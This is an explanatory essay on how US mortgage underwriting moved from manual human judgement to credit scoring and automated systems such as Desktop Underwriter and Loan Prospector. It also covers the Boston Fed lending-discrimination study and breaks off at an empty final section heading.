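# From human judgement to automated approval in mortgage lending, and the changing role of loan officers

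## How was a mortgage approved before the 1990s?

Mortgage underwriting means deciding whether a home loan is worth the risk. In the United States, people did this by hand until the early 1990s. An employee of the lender read the borrower's papers, compared them with written guidelines and made a decision. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released software that made the comparison and returned a recommendation. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) report in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* that lenders used these systems to underwrite around two-thirds of the American mortgages made in 2023.

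Under the older method, called manual or judgmental underwriting, several people handled each loan. The loan officer took the borrower's application and sold them the loan, usually for a commission. A mortgage broker did much the same job as an independent agent, placing the borrower with a lender. The processor collected and checked the documents. The underwriter assessed the risk and decided whether the loan met the rules. Many lenders sold their loans soon after making them and used the money to lend again. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the central buyers in this trade in existing mortgages, known as the secondary market.

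### From the application to the sale

In about 1990, a homebuyer would fill in a standard application form, such as Fannie Mae's Form 1003, at the lender's office, by post, over the telephone or at home with a broker. Grant (2006), the head of a credit-reporting company, recalled in the trade-magazine article *Jump on the bandwagon* that brokers used secretaries with good handwriting because they feared a sloppy application would make the loan look sloppy.

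*Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, described how the loan officer or intake clerk first used the form to judge whether the loan was viable, and could deny it on the spot. After a formal denial, the lender had to send the applicant a notice. Bank examiners worried more about informal denials, in which someone talked the applicant out of filing at all.

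If the couple seemed to have a reasonable chance of approval, the processor began checking their application. Employers confirmed the couple's wages and gave some idea of whether their jobs would last. Banks confirmed their deposits, which also helped to show whether the down payment came from savings, a gift or another loan. In Grant's account, a credit agency compiled the credit history through phone calls and letters, and the lender read the report line by line because it had no credit score. A title search took two or three days and could reveal a defect that cancelled the loan. The appraisal took another ten to twenty days and often changed the loan completely. Processors ordinarily had no authority to refuse anyone, but what they found could still lead to a refusal.

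The file then went to the underwriter, who read all of it and denied the loan, approved it, or approved it with stipulations, meaning conditions that the couple had to meet before closing. If a small down payment left the loan at more than 80 percent of the home's appraised value, secondary-market buyers would not take it without private mortgage insurance, which covers part of the loss on a default. The insurer decided separately whether to insure the loan. Among white applicants in the Boston study who sought this insurance, insurers had refused 75 percent of those the lender denied and under 1 percent of those it approved. The decisions matched partly because insurers and lenders were weighing the same facts.

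After approval, the file returned to the loan officer, who set a closing date, typically 45 to 60 days after the application. The lender copied the closed file and sent it to the investor, and payment arrived a week or two later. Grant estimated that the whole process took two to three months. His company sold the faster electronic replacement, so he had some reason to remember the old process as slow.

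### The tests, and the exceptions to them

Underwriters sorted what they read into three categories, known as the three Cs: capacity, credit and collateral. Capacity is the borrower's ability to repay the loan. Credit is the borrower's record with earlier debts. Collateral is the house, which the lender can sell if the borrower stops paying.

Lenders assessed capacity with two ratios. Housing costs were not to exceed 28 percent of gross monthly income, and total monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, were not to exceed 36 percent, a measure known as the debt-to-income ratio. A household earning $4,000 a month could spend up to $1,120 on housing and $1,440 on all its debts together. If it already paid $400 a month on a car and credit cards, the second limit reduced the amount it could spend on housing to $1,040.

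Underwriters assessed credit by reading the borrower's credit history. They treated a missed mortgage payment as more serious than a late credit card payment, and a bankruptcy or foreclosure in the public record as especially damaging. They judged collateral mostly by the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the appraised value of the house, using a threshold of 80 percent.

Lenders had some flexibility in applying these limits. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes them as "knockout rules", cutoffs that a loan had to clear one by one, but adds that marginal cases called for experience and judgement. Fannie Mae's 1992 guide allowed a higher ratio where the lender had "fully documented compensating factors". An underwriter might excuse heavy debts because of a large down payment,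 a habit of saving, a history of managing high housing costs, or training that promised better pay. The underwriter might excuse a bad credit record because of favourable letters from creditors, or evidence that the trouble came from circumstances that had since changed.

Lenders routinely made exceptions. More than half of the applications in the Boston study exceeded the 28 or the 36 percent benchmark, and lenders approved and sold some loans with ratios above 36 percent on the first measure and some above 44 percent on the second. Fewer than 20 percent of borrowers had no blemish of any kind, and Munnell and colleagues remarked that a computer could probably handle those few. So the 36 percent ceiling is better understood as the point above which an underwriter had to justify approving a loan. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) still sets 36 percent as the maximum for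 manually underwritten loans, with listed exceptions.

### Why two buyers set the rules for everyone

For much of the twentieth century, mortgage lending was local. Savings and loan associations, which took in deposits and made home loans nearby, relied on what they knew of the borrower and the town. Duke University's history of underwriting dates the move towards common standards from 1934, when Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) to insure home loans. The FHA insured only loans that met its requirements, so lenders adapted to them. Fannie Mae, which Congress set up in 1938, bought mostly FHA-insured loans until 1970. That year, Congress created Freddie Mac and let both companies buy conventional mortgages, which have no federal insurance or guarantee. Lenders then began to consult the two companies' guidelines more than the FHA's manual.

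From the mid-1980s, lenders financed most conventional mortgages by selling them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or by swapping them for securities that the two companies guaranteed, according to *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), which was written at the agency that then regulated both companies.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that the guidelines had long been the industry's benchmark even for loans that lenders meant to keep or sold to other investors. They quote a 1995 book by Dennis and Robertson that advises lenders with no plan to sell to follow these "well-conceived underwriting guidelines" anyway. Part of the appeal was probably that loans within the guidelines had more possible buyers if the lender later decided to sell.

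Home builders thought Fannie Mae's rules affected many buyers. When Fannie Mae tightened its standards in 1985, including by requiring higher incomes, the president of the National Association of Home Builders protested that the change would disqualify thousands of potential buyers (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Builders had an incentive to give a high estimate because they wanted to sell houses. Still, the complaint would make little sense if the excluded buyers could easily borrow elsewhere.

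### What the lender promised the buyer

A company buying mortgages in bulk did not meet the borrowers or visit the houses, so it relied on promises the lender made in the sale contract, known as representations and warranties. The lender promised that the borrower's income, debts and savings were as stated, that the documents were genuine, and that the loan met the buyer's guidelines or qualified for an exception. The duties behind these promises are much the same today. Fannie Mae requires a lender to confirm that the borrower's information is accurate and complete, keep documents that support its assessment, assess the risk, and decide whether to approve the loan.

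A lender that sold a mortgage promised the buyer that the loan had been made properly, not that the borrower would pay. If the lender had kept that promise and the borrower later lost a job and defaulted, the buyer bore the loss or shared it with a mortgage insurer. If the lender had overstated the borrower's income, the promise was false from the first day, even if the borrower made every payment on time. The buyer's usual remedy was repurchase, in which the lender took the loan back and returned the money. In practice, buyers often checked the loan file for a broken promise only after a default.

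According to Foote and colleagues, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used this remedy only occasionally, at least until house prices fell in the late 2000s. Lenders also had reason to be careful because, as Munnell and colleagues pointed out, buyers would stop dealing with a lender whose loans defaulted frequently. An underwriter who approved a borrower at 42 percent therefore risked the employer's money, and some of its reputation, on the reasons in the file. Automated approval later complicated this arrangement because the underwriter's judgement was part of what the lender had vouched for.

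### What critics found wrong with it

Two underwriters could read the same file and disagree, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. The engineers who built an early underwriting program for Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, interviewed and observed its experts in order to copy them. They found an art that one generation of underwriters taught the next, and Foote and colleagues quote their conclusion: "The process is intuitive rather than scientific." The engineers had an interest in saying so, because they had a program to promote. A more basic problem was that mortgage defaults are rare. An underwriter who approved 1,000 loans, of which (say) 1 percent failed, would have ten failures to learn from, spread over years and over many combinations of debt, savings and credit history. That is too few to show how much larger a down payment must be to make up for a given amount of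 extra debt. The guidelines underwriters followed had also grown out of lenders' experience, and in 1992 Munnell and colleagues could still write that little was known about how applicants' characteristics related to loan performance.

Manual underwriting was also hard to expand quickly. When interest rates fell, homeowners rushed to replace their mortgages with cheaper ones, and lenders suddenly needed more underwriters for a job that took years to learn. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that this pressure may also have left less time for difficult files, which needed a person most. Countrywide started work on its program in 1991 in response to this kind of problem. It mainly wanted to raise the number of loans per employee and had no plan to change its lending standards.

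The most serious criticism was bias. In the 1930s, the FHA's manual instructed appraisers to put lower values on homes in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, which the Fair Housing Act of 1968 made illegal. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act required lenders to publish data on their mortgages, and from 1990 these data included each applicant's race and income and whether the lender approved the loan. The first figures showed that lenders denied black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as white applicants. Lenders replied that the data left out credit histories, debts and down payments, so the comparison did not prove bias.

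In the Boston study, economists tried to settle the matter by collecting the missing information. They surveyed the 131 lenders in the Boston area that had received at least 25 applications in 1990. They asked for 38 further facts about every black and Hispanic applicant for a conventional mortgage and about a random sample of 3,300 white applicants. They had chosen these facts after asking lenders and underwriters what mattered in a decision. After they removed incomplete files, withdrawn applications and refinancings, 3,062 applications remained, 2,340 from white applicants and 722 from black and Hispanic applicants.

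They then estimated how the probability of denial depended on the borrower's ability to carry the loan, the risk of default, the likely loss in a default and the terms of the loan, and added race to see whether it still made a difference. It did, although the gap in denial rates fell from 18 percentage points to just over 8 (Boston Fed, 2020). White applicants with the same characteristics as the minority applicants would have been denied 20 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the minority applicants. The 1992 working paper reports 17 percent for minority applicants and 11 percent for white applicants, largely because it estimates how minority applicants would have fared with white applicants' files. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Tootell and colleagues, 1996), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, again concluded that race played an important part.

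The gap between white and minority applicants depended on the quality of the application. Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished records. When an application had flaws, the underwriter had to decide whether a compensating factor was good enough, and white applicants seemed to get the benefit of the doubt more often.

Critics objected that race might be a proxy for information that lenders had and the economists did not. In *Mortgage Lending in Boston? A Response to the Critics*, Browne lists their complaints as omitted variables, a badly specified model, data errors and no account of racial differences in foreclosures. The complaint about foreclosures drew the most public attention. Tootell, another of the study's economists, traces it to the economist Gary Becker and to the journalists Brimelow and Spencer, who argued in 1993 that default rates would explain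 the difference in treatment. The argument is usually that if lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those they approved should be unusually safe borrowers and default less often than white borrowers. If they do not, the argument concludes that lenders were only responding to risk.

The inference is weaker than it looks because it compares average default rates, while discrimination affects the cutoff for approval. For example, lenders might accept white applicants with up to a 10 percent chance of default but minority applicants with only up to a 5 percent chance. If most accepted white applicants have a 1 percent chance of default and most accepted minority applicants have a 2 to 5 percent chance, the minority group will default more often on average despite facing the stricter rule.

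Browne replied that race still affected the outcome after the analysis accounted for the concerns of some of the strongest critics. She and Tootell were defending their own work, and no regression can rule out every unmeasured variable. But the study gathered the facts that lenders had named, which made it much less likely that such a variable explained the result. The study covers one city in one year, and it cannot show whether any underwriter meant to discriminate.

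It did show why examiners had found so little evidence of discrimination. Most applications had some flaw, so an examiner could nearly always find a plausible reason for a denial. The typical rejected minority applicant in Boston had a lower income, higher debt ratios and a worse credit history than the typical rejected white applicant, so comparing the rejected files at a single bank would have made the bank look lenient towards minorities. The difference in treatment appeared only when the decisions of many lenders were pooled.

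## How did credit scores replace judgement in consumer lending?

Credit scoring began with finance companies' small cash loans and department stores' sales on credit. These lenders had enough customers who stopped paying to reveal a pattern, but mortgage underwriters rarely did. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives a traditional rule of thumb that a statistical model of default needs at least 1,500 loans that went bad. A lender would need records of 150,000 loans if 1 percent default, or 15,000 if 10 percent do.

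In the 1940s, a few shops, mail-order firms and finance companies started giving points for the answers on an application form, with an expert deciding how much each answer was worth. The firm Fair, Isaac instead used a computer to work out the points from records of who had repaid, and it sold the result to many lenders. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012) reconstructs the firm's history from company papers and interviews with former employees.

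### Fair, Isaac's first scorecards

William Fair and Earl Isaac left the Stanford Research Institute in 1956 to work as independent computer consultants. They specialised in operations research, a military practice of using mathematics to run organisations better. Their first scientific employee, Earl Follett, had already studied how statistics might help screen credit applicants, and in 1957 their firm took up the problem. It wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders. Only one replied, a Missouri subsidiary of American Investment, then the fourth-largest consumer finance company.

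By 1958, Fair, Isaac had installed one system for the St. Louis area and a second for Louisiana, whose borrowers it treated as a separate population. By 1969, seven regional versions covered American Investment's 800 offices. The partners first called their product an "odds quoter" and later a "scorecard", which was easier to explain to a loan office because the product was a table of points printed on stiff card.

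Clerks in small towns had to use the card without a calculator, often with the customer in front of them. Fair, Isaac therefore kept it to about ten or twelve questions and made sure clerks only had to add. More questions might have improved the predictions a little, but clerks would have made more mistakes.

The firm's analysts collected the data by hand, visiting loan offices to photograph the ledger cards and application forms of closed accounts. For each account they needed the borrower's answers on the application and a record of what happened afterwards. Staff in San Rafael, California, then transferred the information from the photographs to punched cards for the computer. Larry Rosenberger, who later ran the company, spent ten days in 1974 travelling between offices in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Kentucky to photograph records for the mail-order firm Spiegel's.

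Poon interviewed people who were proud of the company and unhappy with its later management. They are good sources on how the work was done, but less reliable on how much better the scorecards were than the clerks and managers they replaced.

### How a scorecard works

Suppose a shop has this invented scorecard:

| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| Years in current job | Under 2: 20. From 2 to 7: 30. More than 7: 45 |
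| Home | Rents: 25. Owns: 50 |
| Bank accounts | None: 10. One: 30. Checking and savings: 40 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 70. One: 45. Two or more: 10 |

The shop accepts anyone with at least 150 points. One applicant has been in the same job for three years (30), rents (25), has both kinds of bank account (40) and has made one late payment (45). The total is 140, so the shop refuses. A second applicant started a job last year (20), owns a home (50), has one bank account (30) and has never paid late (70). The shop accepts this applicant, who has 170 points. Under a firm rule requiring two years in the same job, the first applicant would pass and the second would be refused. The Federal Reserve describes a general difference between the two methods. An applicant who fails one knockout rule may never reach the next, while a scorecard lets strength in one area make up for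 weakness in another.

The total stands for odds. Among past customers who scored 150, suppose 30 repaid for every one who defaulted. The odds of repayment are then 30 to 1, and the probability of default is 1 divided by 31, or about 3.2 percent. The general formula is

probability of default = 1 / (odds + 1).

Suppose also that the shop scales its points so that every extra 20 doubles the odds of repayment. At 170 points the odds are 60 to 1 and the probability of default is about 1.6 percent. At 130 points the odds are 15 to 1 and the probability is about 6.3 percent. The refused applicant, at 140, has odds of about 21 to 1 and a probability of default of about 4.5 percent.

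The points can be added because the statistical model usually predicts the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. On this card, an applicant with no late payments has 25 more points than one with a single late payment, which makes the odds of repayment about 2.4 times as high. The model estimates all the points together because the answers overlap. For example, homeowners may also tend to stay longer in their jobs, so estimating the points for each question separately would count some of the same information twice.

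Scorecard results could surprise an experienced lender. Fair, Isaac printed a sample scorecard, probably a composite of several real ones, in a 1977 newsletter. Applicants who had been in their job for less than a year got 35 points, while those who had been there for one to four and a half years got 30. Applicants with no finance company account got 22 points, and those with one got none.

### Which steps still needed a person

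A person had to choose the cutoff of 150. Suppose the shop earns $100 on each customer who repays and loses $3,000 on each who defaults. It then needs 30 customers to repay for each one who defaults, and it breaks even at 150 points. Among 1,000 customers with that score, about 32 would default and cost $96,000, and the other 968 would bring in $96,800. A manager who wanted more customers, or who expected a recession, could reasonably choose another cutoff without changing the scorecard.

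People also made most of the choices that went into the card. Fair, Isaac's analysts and the lender's managers picked a few offices to represent the whole business, and someone had to decide how late a payment must be before an account counted as bad. Lenders had to re-estimate the points as conditions changed. Someone also had to check the applicant's answers, because the card gives the same 50 points to a homeowner and to a renter who claims to own a home. The Federal Reserve points out that a loan officer who reads a file may notice an error in a credit report that a scoring model would miss.

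Lenders' past judgements also influenced the new scorecards. A lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so a scorecard built from its closed accounts contains little information about the kinds of people it used to turn away. Poon goes further, arguing that the early scorecard predicted how a particular lender's accounts would turn out given how that lender ran its business, and that it was a mistake to treat the result as a measurement of the borrower.

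### How the law made room for scoring

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 barred discrimination in mortgages, but credit scoring played no part in the debate over the law because mortgage lenders did not use it. Scoring became an issue when Congress turned to other kinds of credit. In 1972, the National Commission on Consumer Finance, which Congress had set up in 1968, endorsed scoring. It argued that a lender with statistics could show that a factor predicted repayment, while a lender without them might be relying on intuition or an "ancient rule of thumb". Five of the commission's six political appointees dissented from parts of the report, and some complained that its academic staff had based policy on econometrics.

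Leonor Sullivan, who led the House's work on the bill, wanted lenders to look at the individual's creditworthiness and stop relying on loss statistics for a class of debtors. Her objection applied to the basic method of scoring, which predicts what one person will do from what similar people did.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to consider an applicant's sex or marital status. Congress then extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. Fair, Isaac and its customers opposed the restrictions, arguing that if a forbidden factor predicted default, removing it would make the score less accurate and the decisions less fair. They were right about prediction, but the politicians thought that some grounds for refusing a person were wrong even if they predicted default.

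Regulation B, the rules the Federal Reserve wrote to put the Act into effect, gives age special treatment. It allows a scoring system to consider an applicant's age, within limits, if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", meaning that its points must come from data and be statistically valid. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction.

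According to BankersOnline, a trade site on banking rules, the definition exists to govern the use of age. Regulation B has only two categories for this purpose, so a system that fails the statistical test counts as judgmental even if a computer runs it, though a lender may still use it. The Federal Reserve's official commentary adds that the Act covers every method of evaluating credit, whether a person or a scoring system does it, without declaring scoring fairer than judgement.

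Poon argues that the law nevertheless encouraged lenders to adopt credit scoring. A lender accused of discrimination could produce its scorecard to show which facts it had considered and how much each had counted, all of which was fixed before anyone applied. An underwriter had nothing comparable to show, as the Boston study of mortgage lending later showed.

Her argument fits the timing, since most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers were using scoring by the end of the 1970s. But credit cards were spreading in the same years, and they gave lenders another strong reason to use scoring. A card account is a small loan with a small expected profit, and paying someone to study each application could easily use up that profit. Scoring a few million applicants costs little more than scoring a few hundred. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the growth in scoring came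 from the law.

A scorecard that leaves out race can still produce unequal results, because other answers, such as whether someone owns a home, may differ between groups. For this reason, the Federal Reserve Board endorsed an "effects test", which allows regulators to challenge a practice for its effect on a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate.

### From one lender's files to a general score

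Early scorecards relied mainly on the application form and the lender's own records. Credit bureaus, the firms that collect repayment records from many lenders, were too local to offer much more. In the 1960s, even the largest covered only a few cities. Cheaper computing and many mergers produced a national system over the late 1970s and 1980s.

That made it possible to build a general score that used only a person's credit record and worked for any lender. Management Decision Systems introduced the MDS Bankruptcy Score in 1987, and Fair, Isaac developed a competing score called Prescore at about the same time. By the end of the decade, a card company could buy the scores of people who had never been its customers and send offers to those it wanted. Fair, Isaac's version became the FICO score.

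The FICO score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on any of their debts, typically over the next 18 to 24 months. Scores usually range from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Fair, Isaac says payment history accounts for about 35 percent of the score's predictive accuracy, the amount owed for 30 percent, the length of the credit history for 15 percent, and new borrowing and the mix of credit types for about 10 percent each. By the company's figures, about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, against less than 1 percent among those at 760 or above.

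The general score covers only credit, one of the mortgage underwriter's three Cs. It does not include income, so it cannot measure capacity, and it contains nothing about the house. It also leaves out people with no credit record or too little of one to score, a group that industry estimates in 2007 put at 35 to 50 million Americans. Lenders who wanted to serve them had to gather evidence another way, and they were more willing to do this for a house or car loan than for a credit card.

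### What happened when one lender switched

Most lenders adopted scoring without leaving a clear record of what changed. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines an exception loan by loan, a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or bad credit records. Its average applicant had a household income of about $28,000, and almost a third of applicants had no bank account. The cars sold for around $8,000 or $9,000, and the loans carried interest rates close to 30 percent.

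Until 2001, the company did not look at credit bureau records. Dealership staff asked applicants about their work, income and debts, but left much of what they learned unrecorded. Every buyer had to put down at least $600. At the end of June 2001, the company began scoring applicants with its own formula, which used bureau data. Riskier applicants now had to put down as much as $1,500, and safer ones could borrow more and buy better cars.

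The economists compared 2000 with July 2001 to June 2002. They could not apply the company's formula to the earlier applicants because the company had never collected their credit histories. Instead, they sorted applicants in both periods into low, medium and high risk by income and debt-to-income ratio, using the rule that best matched the company's later grades.

Before credit scoring, almost one in four high-risk applicants bought a car. Afterwards, that share fell by more than half. The default rate among high-risk buyers fell from 70 to 62 percent, and the company's profit on each loan to them rose by about $1,200. Low-risk applicants bought cars about as often as before, but they bought better ones. The average price they paid rose by $1,125, while the cars cost the company only $431 more. Profit on each loan to them rose by about $1,060, mostly because they were repaying larger loans.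 Some of the gain therefore came from selling more expensive cars to low-risk buyers at a higher markup.

A mortgage underwriter would have been puzzled that, among these applicants, those with more debt relative to their income were generally better risks. This was presumably because the debt meant that other lenders had trusted them.

The study has no comparison company that kept the old method, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. The economists argue that this is unlikely. Advertising and salespeople's incentives stayed the same, and profits rose at every dealership. Unemployment was higher in the second period, which should have made repayment worse, and allowing for it made the estimated gains larger. But the company changed its loan terms along with its information, so we can't tell from the study how well the formula would have done against the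 staff if both had been free to set down payments by risk.

Before scoring, the most profitable third of dealerships earned about $1,000 more per sale than the least profitable third. If the gap arose because some managers judged borrowers better, a shared scoring system should have narrowed it. In the 2009 draft it did not, and the economists suspected that the more profitable dealerships were better at collecting payments. The journal version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013), reported that scoring did narrow the differences in profit. The published result deserves more weight, but because the finding reversed between versions, it is less certain than the gain from scoring of about $1,000 per loan, which appears in both.

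### How the score entered mortgage lending

Mortgage lenders were late to adopt scoring, probably in part because a mortgage is large enough to pay for an underwriter's time. The decisive push came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought their loans. Both endorsed credit scoring in 1995, according to American Banker's *Fair, Isaac Sees Wider Use of Credit Scoring*. The Federal Reserve adds that they recommended both the FICO score and the MDS Bankruptcy Score. Lenders already followed the two companies' guidelines even for loans they meant to keep, so their recommendation reached most of the industry.

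In an earlier article, *From new deal institutions to capital markets* (2009), Poon traces how the two companies put the FICO score into their automated underwriting systems, which also used the borrower's debts and down payment. Use of the score then spread to the rest of the industry. She argues that this helped divide mortgages into two markets. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's cautious reading of the score defined the "prime" market, and other investors used the score to pick out riskier "subprime" loans they were willing to buy. Lenders came to treat a score of 620 as a rough border between the two.

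Poon argues against the idea that subprime lending arose by itself once private investors took over from government-sponsored ones. She makes a good case that those investors relied on the credit score, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had made standard. Her history cannot show how much subprime lending there would have been without the score, because investors might have found another way to rank borrowers.

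Fair, Isaac earned a fee each time a lender ordered a score, and several firms might order one for the same mortgage. Poon reports that the company's revenue grew from $25 million to $250 million in less than ten years, mostly because of FICO.

Scores also began to change how closely people read files. In the late 1990s, Roger Smith, who ran mortgage sales at Compass Bank in Alabama, told American Banker that underwriters could read a file less closely once it had a passing score. He was describing a time saving from a sales manager's point of view, and underwriters may have seen it differently.

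Mortgage brokers could also blame the FICO score when a homebuyer was turned down. Most buyers had never heard of the score and could not see it, and they wanted to know what it was. After California passed a law on the matter in 2000, and facing the prospect of federal rules, Fair, Isaac set up a website where people could pay to see their own scores.

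## How did Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector work, and how did they spread?

Lenders still had to weigh a borrower's FICO score against the borrower's income, savings and down payment. In the 1990s, automated underwriting systems took over this task, using data from the application and the credit report.

Some automated underwriting systems, called expert systems, copied the rules that experienced underwriters used. Others were statistical and used records of past loans to predict whether a new loan would default. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector (LP) predicted defaults from the start. Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) at first mainly applied the company's manual guidelines and only later worked like LP.

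### Copying the underwriter

CLUES (Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System) was one of the first automated underwriting systems that a lender used on a large scale. Countrywide modelled it on its own underwriters, writing their reasoning as a set of rules. In an invented example, a rule might accept debts of between 36 and 40 percent of income if the borrower makes a down payment of at least 20 percent and has three months of mortgage payments in savings. Under manual underwriting, someone would have had to justify the same exception in the file.

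*Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) describes CLUES, a program that assessed loans using selected facts from the application, the credit report and the appraisal. If CLUES approved a loan, Countrywide paid out the money with no further review. Otherwise a human underwriter took over the file, so the program could not refuse a borrower on its own.

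American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages* (about 1991) reports that Countrywide planned to build the expert system into Edge, its own loan-processing software, and to join IBM in selling the system to other lenders. Countrywide also planned to increase the loans it serviced (collected payments on) from $17 billion to $80 billion by 1996.

Countrywide's CLUES went into use in February 1993. Two years later it was processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches. By 1996 it was evaluating 600 loans a day, as Stobie and Winner (1996) report in *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide*.

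CLUES treated the same file the same way every time. Foote and colleagues quote an industry specialist, William Makuch, who acknowledged in 1998 that expert systems had brought speed and consistency but complained that their builders had copied manual underwriting "without much consideration of whether the manual-underwriting thought process was optimal". If underwriters were too strict with borrowers who had heavy debts, for example, a system that copied them faithfully would be too strict as well, and would repeat the mistake thousands of times a month.

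Fannie Mae had been a leader in this kind of program, and the early versions of DU mostly automated its existing manual guidelines. Its officials eventually decided that the system also had to use the findings of default models. By 1997, DU's builders wrote that it applied both rules of thumb and statistics (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, *Desktop Underwriter*, 1997). Johnson and Tzur-Ilan date the change to about the same year, when DU began to apply rules very similar to LP's. They use the gap of two or three years between LP's adoption of the new rules and DU's to compare lenders that automated the old rules with lenders that adopted the new ones, and so estimate the new rules' effect on borrowing and house prices.

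### Predicting which loans would fail

Mortgage insurers tried statistical prediction before most lenders did. One of them, PMI, began working in the 1980s on AURA, a system that gave each loan a risk score from 1 to 100. Pafenberg explains that insurers wanted to judge the loans they covered and to offer underwriting to small and medium-sized lenders.

Freddie Mac bought loans from lenders all over the country, so it had plenty of defaults to learn from when building its own statistical system. Its analysts used much the same method as Fair, Isaac, but they could add facts about the house and the mortgage to the borrower's credit record.

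Credit scores and down payments predicted default well. In Freddie Mac's data, borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those with scores above 660. The debt-to-income ratio, which manual underwriters had watched closely, added little predictive power once a model included the other factors. Foote and colleagues suggest this is because people often stop paying after something goes wrong, such as losing a job. A borrower with no income cannot afford the payments, however low the ratio was when the loan was made.

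Freddie Mac published one scorecard of this kind, a single page called the Gold Measure Worksheet, for underwriters who were assessing loans in its Affordable Gold programme by hand. The worksheet counted units of risk, so a low total was good, and a loan with 15 units or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues used it to score three hypothetical loans:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
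|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| Total | 14: accept | 17: too risky | 15: accept |

Loan B passes the old 36 percent test but fails the worksheet, while the other two loans do the reverse.

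Foote and colleagues conclude that the worksheet gave little importance to debt. That seems slightly too strong, since the debt ratio counts 30 units against Loan A, more than anything else in the table. Across these three loans, the credit score makes a difference of up to 33 units and the debt ratio up to 30. A good credit score now offset heavy debt by a fixed amount, no matter who read the file.

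The worksheet is only a guide to how LP worked, because Freddie Mac kept LP's weights secret. LP could also handle far more combinations of risk than a printed page. Pafenberg reports that most mortgage scoring models weighed more than ten basic facts and could handle millions of combinations.

### From the application to the result

A loan officer or broker first typed the application into loan-processing software. As Pafenberg described the process in 2004, a broker could then send the file to a lender or directly to DU or LP. To send it directly, the broker needed a sponsor, which was a lender approved to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

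The system also needed the borrower's credit data. The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, TransUnion and Experian, each keep their own files, so one person can have three different FICO scores. Mortgage buyers and insurers generally required two scores for each borrower and told lenders to use the lower.

DU or LP then applied its rules or its model to the whole file. During a refinancing wave in the late 1990s, A.W. Pickel, who ran a mortgage company in Kansas, told American Banker that the evaluation came back in four minutes (*Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*).

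For most conventional loans, LP returned either "accept" or "caution". An "accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without analysing it further. After a "caution", an underwriter had to assess the loan by hand, but Freddie Mac might still buy it. For loans backed by the FHA or the Department of Veterans Affairs, the labels were "accept" and "refer", and a "refer" also sent the file to an underwriter. Freddie Mac told American Banker that LP classified most applications as acceptable. The rest went back to the lender for a closer look, with guidelines for improving them.

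DU gave a credit recommendation, on whether the loan met Fannie Mae's credit standards, and an eligibility recommendation, on whether it was a kind of loan Fannie Mae bought. Lenders saw the two combined in labels such as "Approve/Eligible". A borrower with excellent credit could still get an ineligible result, for instance by asking for a loan above Fannie Mae's size limit. A "refer" credit result meant a manual review, as it did in LP.

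Neither system had a result that required the lender to reject the borrower. After a "caution" or a "refer", a person had to decide whether to turn down the applicant.

The recommendation came with a list of the documents and the type of appraisal that the loan required, and the list was shorter for safer borrowers. Roger Conley, a Fannie Mae vice president, told American Banker that lenders now confirmed the borrower's job verbally for between a fifth and a quarter of the company's new loans. Under the old method, every borrower had to produce a pay stub or a W-2, the tax form on which an employer reports wages. Where there was good data on similar houses nearby, an appraiser might only have to look at the property from the street. DU reports still have this structure. Wolters Kluwer's *User Scenario*, a help page for its lending software, describes a report that summarizes the borrower,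 the mortgage and the property, then gives the risk and eligibility results, then lists what the lender must verify.

DU's builders designed it to work with "incomplete, unverified and conflicting data", so a loan officer could run an application before anyone had checked the borrower's pay or savings. But the recommendation applied only to the figures entered. If the officer entered an income of $5,000 a month and the pay stubs later showed $4,300, the lender could not rely on the approval and needed to run the corrected figures.

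Some lenders ran every application through one of the systems, and their underwriters read only the files it did not accept. These lenders often did this even for loans they did not plan to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, because an "accept" was evidence that a loan met prime market standards.

### How much more a household could borrow

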